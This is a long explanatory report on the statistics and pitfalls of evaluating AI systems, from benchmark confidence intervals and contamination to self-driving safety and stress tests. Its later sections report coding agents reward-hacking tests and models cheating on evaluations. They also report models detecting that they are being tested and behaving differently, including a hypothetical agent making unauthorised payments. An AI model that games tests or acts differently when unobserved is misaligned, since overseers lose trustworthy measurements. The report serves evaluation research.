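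Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the model assigns each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty. Ability minus difficulty gives the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A system with ability 2 has an 88% chance of answering correctly at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 27% at difficulty 3. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population of questions, usually with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates all of these quantities together.

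The mixed model was tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to plain averaging but narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the model's added assumptions. If question difficulties fall into two clusters instead of one bell shape, for example, the intervals may be misleading, so evaluators need to check that the model fits the data.

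The method also shows differences that an average hides. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions, which made them closer to the steady model's. A developer could look for the table problems that the models get wrong. On the logic task, where results on the same question varied more, running each question again would make more sense.

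### Comparing two versions question by question

A developer with a new version of the retinal model usually wants to know whether it is better than the old one. Suppose the old version flags 360 of 400 diseased eyes (90%) and the new one flags 372 (93%). If the developer had tested them on separate sets of 400 eyes, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3.9 points either way, so the new version might be no better.

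But both versions were tested on the same eyes, and an eye that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Eyes that both versions catch, or both miss, don't affect the difference between them, so the developer can concentrate on the eyes where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 eyes, and the new version catches 16 that the old one missed but misses 4 that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The margin on the 3-point gain falls to about 2.2 points, so the interval no longer includes zero.

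The developer could not have learned this from the totals alone. The two versions might instead have missed entirely different eyes, with 40 disagreements in favour of the new version and 28 in favour of the old. The scores would still be 90% and 93%, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Readers cannot make this comparison from total scores, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish the result for every question.

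Pairing also identifies the four eyes that the new version has begun to miss. If all four have the same kind of damage, the health service might keep the old version despite its lower score.

For language models, the evaluator averages repeated runs on each question and compares those averages. Public rankings often depend on differences that need this kind of comparison. On a 500-task benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80.9% gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 84% for accuracy on similar tasks, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better until someone compares the models task by task.

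### What a 90% success rate means over several runs

Suppose an agent reconciles a shop's accounts every night and succeeds in 90% of its runs. If failures are independent, the chance of five good nights in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For ten nights it is 35%, and for twenty it is 12%. To have a 90% chance of twenty good nights in a row, the agent would need to succeed in about 99.5% of its runs. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take around 600 runs without a failure.

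The result is very different if the failures depend on the input. Perhaps the agent always succeeds for nine shops in ten and always fails for the tenth, whose bank exports its statements in an odd format. The average success rate is still 90%, but nine shops have no failures in twenty nights, and the tenth learns on the first night that it needs another solution. Testing each shop once could not distinguish the two agents.

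Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this kind of difference at Princeton in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the work, with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics. The later version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web browsing and work on files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

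The twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For outcome consistency, the researchers calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average the results over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The metric therefore means little without the success rate. With only five runs per task, chance also raises the score a little. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 instead of zero.

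Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models frequently matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the request. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

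If models improved until they always succeeded, they would also be consistent, and reliability would need no separate attention. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may or may not be consistent, as the two accounting agents show. The difference matters most when nobody checks the work, as when a shop lets the agent file its accounts unattended.

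The study's conclusions about particular models should be treated with caution. With only 26 tasks, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% can reach 15 percentage points either way, even if the agent repeats each task many times. The researchers also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes one source of variation, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

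### Failures too rare to count

The researchers left safety out of the combined score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Because the catastrophic failures are rare, they are the hardest to measure by counting.

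Engineers had to decide how many tests were enough long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the software has a constant probability *p* of failing on each input, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so *p* has to be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. At that rate, a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is far too few to estimate *p* well.

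Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. One is to measure how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 over the first six faults. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Another is to use redundant systems. If two retinal models each miss 5% of diseased eyes and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of those eyes. But a cataract that hides the damage from one model will probably hide it from the other, and Butler and Finelli found no adequate basis for assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

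They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrink to about 16 months. The retinal model may not qualify, even though a computer can process thousands of photographs in an hour, because somebody also has to establish the right answer for each one. Butler and Finelli warned that this can take much longer than running the program.

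Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This figure again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

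That is the best case, in which the fleet causes no deaths. If it does cause deaths, estimating its death rate to within 20% means driving until about 96 have occurred, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for the equivalent claim about injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not prove the cars safe in terms of deaths, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods developers used.

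### Waymo's record and the freeway closures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Even if no one had died in any of its crashes, this would fall just short of the 275 million miles. The total also combines different versions of the software, each of which Waymo approves separately, so each version has driven far fewer miles.

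The evidence on injuries is far stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo had about 182 such crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, and that is enough to bring the margin of error on Waymo's rate down to about 15% of its value. Establishing a large difference takes much less driving than measuring a small rate precisely, as the crashes with serious injury or death show. These were 95% fewer, and the rounded figures imply about three, against 58 expected from human drivers. Three crashes give a very imprecise rate (the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes), but even 8.8 is far below 58.

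Waymo chose the comparison, but it publishes the underlying data, takes its crashes from mandatory reports to the federal safety regulator and uses methods that have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes than for human drivers, 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles in four markets. In Austin, however, the study found a higher rate than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both Austin findings may be right because the studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, but a resident of Austin would learn little from the four-market average.

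On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo's cars had kept entering work zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May, and the department called this an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after*, 2026).

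The record did not reveal this problem, partly because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and a car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone doesn't add to the number of injury crashes. Rare failures also have little effect on an average taken over many miles. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a freeway closure once in 10,000 miles and wrongly enters one closure in 1,000. That makes about 27 incursions over 271 million miles, or 0.1 per million miles. Even if every incursion injured somebody, the overall injury-crash rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, still about 80% below the human figure, while road workers would face a hazard that a careful human driver rarely creates.

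The three cars on Route 101 also show that test cases from one fleet can fail to be independent. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so their three failures are closer to one case than to three. Likewise, a hundred cars passing one well-marked closure provide much less evidence than cars passing a hundred different closures. To show that a repaired car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without an incursion. At the invented rate above, that would take 30 million miles of driving, unless its engineers deliberately search for difficult closures or build them on a test track.

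## Why can a system pass its tests and still miss the goal?

Adding test cases reduces only sampling error, so a good result on a large test can still be misleading. The test may measure something other than the goal, the training data may have included the test material, someone may have tuned the system to score well on the test, or the system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

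### The test measures something else

A test's validity is how well it measures what its makers say it measures. The same test can be valid for one claim and not for another. In the second retinal team's test set, most of the diseased eyes had only mild damage. This made it a valid test of whether a system could detect retinopathy in general, but a poor test of whether it could detect disease that threatens sight.

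Developers often make much broader claims about language model benchmarks, such as that they measure "reasoning" or "safety". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers support these claims. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts reviewed those. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew all their questions from data that were easy to get. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

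A test can miss its goal when it reuses convenient questions that were written for another purpose. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it handles awkward numbers.

The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement, so the review's percentages depend on fairly subjective judgements.

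Benchmark scores can also give evidence of validity. If two benchmarks test the same ability, they should rank models in much the same order, and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as they agreed with each other. A shared scoring format, such as free text marked by a language model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

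A test score can partly reflect something other than what the test is meant to measure, as with BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by improving its reasoning without reducing its bias. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

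The correlations have other possible explanations. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so reasoning and knowledge scores rise together even without any other link between them, and the analysis does not remove this effect. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks may only mean that "safety" covers several unrelated things. The method can also support a benchmark. OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, correlated much more strongly with other tests of excessive refusal than with any test of ability.

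Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to first define the ability they want to measure, state which parts of it they leave out, and draw questions from its whole range. They also recommend testing side skills separately. For example, a model that must answer in a strict data format may score low because it struggles with the format rather than the subject. Finally, they recommend reading the wrong answers to check whether the model lacked the intended ability or failed for another reason.

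This advice does not settle what a contested term such as "logical reasoning" means. A good sample of primary-school arithmetic problems supports a claim about primary-school arithmetic, but people can still disagree about whether it supports a claim about logical reasoning. Realistic tasks also take longer to write and mark, so test makers usually have to use fewer of them.

### The answers were in the training data

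Contamination means that the training data contains test material. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without relying on memory, but has memorised the solutions to a fifth of the benchmark. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 68%, but on new tasks it will score 60%.

Contamination can be less obvious in medical data. If patients come for screening every year, a developer might train the retinal model on last year's photographs and test it on this year's photographs of the same patients. The model could recognise the pattern of a patient's blood vessels and repeat last year's grade.

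In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small language models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Ten copies or fewer barely changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them almost to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the scores fell back to those of models trained without the test problems, which were close to zero.

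So these models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics. The largest had 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a current commercial model, so the figure of 100 copies cannot be applied to today's systems. Models this small also solve almost none of the problems without memorising the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger model would learn something general from the same exposure.

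Outsiders rarely know what commercial models were trained on, so they look for signs of contamination in the outputs. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, every model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from the software's later history.

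Such examples prove exposure but do not show how many points it adds to a score. To estimate this, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote some code and reworded the tasks, without changing what the programs do. Four models' success rates then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini's, for example, fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. The model with the largest fall was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming had the most effect, while rewording the tasks had little effect on its own.

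The disguised projects may simply have been harder to work in. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the disguise left the model's pass rate unchanged at 17.3%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. A fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer solved tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

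Another method, described in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is to give a model the first 60% of a problem and check whether its continuation contains the right answer. A model that often succeeds has probably seen the problems before. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write whole programs, measures how many of an agent's sequences of 12 consecutive code tokens (words or symbols) also occur in the original project. Claude Fable 5's code shared more than half of its sequences with the original in 30 tasks, while the code of eight other models did so in none. The overlap is therefore unlikely to come only from standard ways of writing such code.

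Failing to detect that a model has learned from test questions proves less than detecting it. Some models learn from test questions during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors did little better than guessing in such cases, although its own method improved on them.

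Developers can remove the tasks they find are affected. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did this for the headline coding scores of Claude Opus 4.7. But the resulting scores are hard to compare between companies, because each company may remove different tasks.

### NIST's sequestered tests

It is safer to keep the test away from developers from the start. NIST (2026) announced a voluntary programme in July that does this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). An organisation gives NIST unpublished data and a task. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the data in a closed-off environment and publishes the scores. The organisation learns how well the models do its task, and the developers cannot train on the test items.

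NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests. In the first, a model classifies 641 image patches from experiments with quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. The second has 10,000 trials on whether software has correctly identified variants in a human genome. The third has 3,000 trials on whether video frames show a public safety event. In its road map, NIST (2026) foresees hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

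NIST's *AITE Test Results* began with a single unnamed example model. On the genome test, its average error rate was 56.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.9% to 57.2%. The score weights wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally. If it is their plain average, as the name implies, a coin toss would give about 50%. A result worse than chance may mean that the model misread the images or the instructions, but outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the test items.

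Outsiders cannot audit AITE's secret tests, just as they cannot audit Cognition's private tasks, so participants have to trust NIST and the data's owners to find any faults. Keeping the data secret also does not improve the tests' validity. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that AITE has few datasets so far and that its results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. A health service that wanted to use AITE to choose a retinal model would have to supply photographs from its own clinics.

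### Somebody optimises against the test

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of measures to lose their value when they become targets. A measure is useful as long as the easiest ways to improve it also serve the goal, but people who try hard to improve it will also find ways that don't.

Suppose the health service pays its supplier a bonus for every point of sensitivity above 90%. The supplier can earn it by lowering the model's cut-off until it flags 99% of diseased eyes, but also 40% of healthy ones. With 30 diseased eyes in every 1,000, false alarms rise from 97 to 388. The specialists' waiting list grows, and some patients with serious disease may lose their sight before a specialist examines them. The sensitivity measurement is still accurate, but it no longer shows whether the service is reaching its goal.

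Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If training rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests, the agent becomes more likely to do whatever led to a pass. An agent asked for a program that sorts any list might write one that returns the correct order only for the list in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures how often this happens. A monitoring model receives the visible tests and a set of hidden ones, and flags programs that copy expected answers from the visible tests or return fixed values. The reward hacking rate is the share of confirmed cheats among the programs that pass the visible tests. A buyer who saw only the pass rate would count these cheats as successes. The rate leaves out failed programs because a model that failed everything would otherwise appear never to cheat. The rate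 rose in every model after further training, and reached 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, after reinforcement learning.

Hidden tests are the usual remedy. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents build larger pieces of software and can see tests of individual features, such as single database commands. Hidden tests then combine the features as a real user would. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but pass rates on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* is more cautious, because an agent can also fail hidden tests through an honest mistake. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, which could reflect either reward hacking or honest mistakes. In both cases the software does not do what the user needs, but a developer has to know the cause to repair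 the agent.

Evaluators can separate cheating from error by using tasks that an honest agent must fail. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems where one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so correct code fails that test. The instructions forbid changing the tests or writing special cases for them, and tell the agent to stop and explain if it cannot complete the task. An agent that passes has almost certainly broken the rules. However, its behaviour on an impossible task may not show how often it would cheat on a task it could solve honestly.

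Cheating can also make a capability estimate unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable. Other models also cheat. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, every model in one analysis of cyber-security tests attempted to cheat in some runs, with no clear link to how capable the model was.

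Hidden tests and careful reading of the logs make cheating easier to find, but their value depends on how developers use the results. A developer who runs 50 versions of an agent on the hidden tests and releases the one that does best has fitted the agent to those tests, just as trying ten cut-offs fits the retinal model to its test photographs. Even tests that developers don't use to make development decisions need replacing from time to time.

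### The model recognises the test

Some language models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave better because someone is testing it, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Suppose an accounting agent makes an unauthorised payment in 1% of the tasks it treats as tests and in 5% of the tasks it treats as real. It treats 80% of the evaluator's tasks as tests, so the evaluator measures a rate of 1.8%. In ordinary use, the agent mistakes only 10% of tasks for tests, so the rate is 4.6%.

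Researchers have measured in several ways whether models recognise that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read written records of alignment tests (tests of whether a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions), identified them as tests and often worked out their exact purpose. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses two measures. In the unprompted measure, evaluators count how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers. In the prompted measure, they ask the model to distinguish test material from real use. Both measures are incomplete, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or may distinguish tests from real use when asked but otherwise behave the same in both.

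Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal calculations could separate test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The internal calculations therefore contain information that separates the two groups, but this result does not show that the information affects what the models do. Some of it may reflect differences in topic or style.

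The same paper cites a 2026 case, documented by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

One remedy is to build tests from records of real use. A developer takes a sample of past conversations that users have allowed it to study, removes personal details, and has the new model write the next reply. The aim is to make the test tasks match the tasks in use, not to make it impossible for the model to recognize a test. According to the UK AISI case study, a kind of task that makes a model suspect a test will raise the same suspicion in use. In the invented example, the agent would take 10% of the tasks for tests in both settings, so the evaluator would measure the true rate of 4.6%.

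The argument covers only suspicion that comes from the task itself. An accounting agent cannot make real payments during a test, so the evaluator has to simulate the bank, and a poor simulation may give the test away. A past conversation also contains the old model's replies, and the new model might never have led the user to the same point. The hardest cases are high-stakes tasks that people do not yet give to AI systems, so no records of them exist. According to the case study, a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever it meets such a task.

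### More cases or better cases?

A larger test set would fix none of these four problems. If the evaluator gave the accounting agent 100 times as many tasks of the same kind, the confidence interval would be a tenth as wide, but it would still surround 1.8% instead of 4.6%. The larger test might look more trustworthy than the small one. Bean and colleagues argue that a small, well-designed set of questions can be more valid than a large one. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 47.5% used synthetic examples, which make a set larger but not necessarily more representative.

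A better design would help with all four problems. It can fix poor validity if people agree on what the goal means. New or sequestered tasks prevent contamination until the material leaks. Hidden tests limit optimisation only while developers don't use them to choose between versions. Realistic tasks reduce the problem of systems recognising that they are being tested, but don't remove it. Even a test with none of these faults measures behaviour only in the conditions it samples, and two models with equal scores may behave very differently elsewhere.

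## What does a stress test show that an ordinary test does not?

A stress test uses inputs or conditions chosen to be harder than those of the ordinary test, or different from them. For the retinal model, these might be blurred photographs or photographs from a camera the clinic is about to buy.

Other kinds of test have similar names. The Australian government's *Statement 28*, part of a standard for AI in public agencies, lists several of them separately. Load testing measures response times and resource use under heavy traffic, for example when 20 clinics send photographs to the retinal software at once. Software can pass a load test even if all its answers are wrong. In adversarial testing, people try to break the system's security and privacy measures, while stress tests cover conditions that arise without an attacker, such as a cataract or a badly focused camera. In a bank stress test,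 a regulator specifies an imaginary recession and the bank uses financial models to calculate its losses, because nobody can put the bank through the recession. A tester can, however, run the retinal model on real blurred photographs.

### Subgroups, shifted conditions and matched pairs

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe three forms of stress test. The simplest, a stratified evaluation, needs no new inputs, because the tester divides the ordinary test set into subgroups and calculates the result for each. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* did this for a retinal model whose developers had set the cut-off to catch 90% of referable disease. Sensitivity was above 90% on average for most age groups, but only 82.5% for people aged 65 and over.

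The same study shows why a tester should look at more than one measure. The model was slightly better at scoring diseased eyes above healthy ones in Caucasian patients than in Asian or African patients, yet its sensitivity for Caucasian patients was only 84.0%. The problem therefore seems to be the shared cut-off. The developer could lower it for Caucasian patients, though this would cause more false alarms. Subgroup results need large samples, however, because a tester who compares 20 small subgroups will probably find one that looks bad by chance.

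In a shifted evaluation, the tester changes the conditions in one specific way and measures the average result again. The tester can alter existing data by computer or use new data, such as photographs taken with another camera. *Transformer-Based Deep Learning for Population-Scale Retinal Image Screening of Ophthalmic Disorders* reports that every model lost accuracy when researchers darkened retinal photographs, brightened them or reduced their contrast. The losses differed greatly, and ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, had the largest.

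A contrastive evaluation uses matched pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. For *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, researchers in southern India photographed the same patients with a portable automatic camera and a larger, manually operated one. Both photographs show the same retina, so if a model grades them differently, the cause is the photograph rather than the patient. The mirrored photographs in the metamorphic test described earlier are also matched pairs.

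Comparing results pair by pair reveals changes that cancel out in an average, just as it does when comparing two model versions. The retinal model may catch nearly as many diseased eyes with a new camera as with the old one, but miss different eyes.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test set but behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, many pairs of numbers satisfy the equation x + y = 10, and the equation gives no basis for choosing one pair over another.

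D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the number of people that one infected person infects per day at the start, and *D*, the number of days for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/*D*.

Data from the first weeks determine only this difference. The rate is 0.15 if β is 0.35 and *D* is 5, but also if β is 0.2 and *D* is 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so a forecaster can't use the fit to choose between them. But the share of the population infected at one time peaks at about 11% in the first version and about 40% in the second.

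A neural network has millions of internal numbers, and the arbitrary factor that affects their final values is usually the random seed. The seed determines their starting values and often the order of the training examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another.

Some failures outside the test set come from the training data rather than from underspecification. Doctors often draw ink around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a diagnostic model that relied heavily on the ink. Because the ink helps to predict the label in such data, any model that scores as well as possible will use it. Retraining with another seed will reproduce the fault, so the developer has to change the data. When a procedure is underspecified, the same data allow both a good model and a bad one, so the developer may be able to get the good one without losing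 accuracy on the ordinary test. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients relied partly on the time of day in their records. A preliminary version trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test.

### Fifty image classifiers and ten retinal models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the models' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On images with the most severe of five levels of pixelation, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

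The lower average shows that this training procedure produces models that perform badly on pixelated images. How badly each model performs depends on chance, as the wider spread shows.

The spread was much smaller under more natural conditions. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the 50 models averaged 25.9% accuracy. The standard deviation was 0.2 points, about twice the figure for comparable ImageNet images. Even so, two models typically gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of the comparable ones. A larger classifier, trained first on far more images, was more accurate, averaging 55.5% on pixelated images. But its accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, more than twice ResNet-50's.

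The researchers also trained ten retinal models that differed only in some of their random starting values. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The ten models' results varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The stress test had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, and a smaller sample produces more variation. A statistical test indicated that sample size was unlikely to explain the whole difference (*p* = 0.007).

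For two of the ten models, the relationship between risk scores and actual rates of disease was nearly the same on each familiar camera but differed on the fifth. On that camera, a score of 0.3 might correspond to disease in 20% of eyes under one model and 40% under the other (the percentages are invented). A clinic that bought the camera and kept its old cut-off would refer different patients depending on which of the ten models it had received, and the ordinary test gave no reason to choose between them.

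*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with the same average accuracy give some patients different predictions only because the models were trained with different random seeds. A developer who has trained several models can look for patients on whom they disagree and send those cases to a human grader.

### What later work found for language models

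D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained it five times from scratch and adapted each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one ordinary test set, but their scores varied far more on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share the same words.

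Language models have since grown much larger, and the evidence on whether size solves the problem is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Benchmark accuracy was largely stable, with two outliers. But on individual questions, runs of the same size agreed only moderately (about 0.5, where 1 is complete agreement). Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, because models this small get many questions wrong. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

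The variation can also return when developers adapt a finished model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same additional training, depending on the random seed. The reward models that developers use to score answers during training vary too. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues built 25 reward models for each task and size, with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary data. When two models from different original training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

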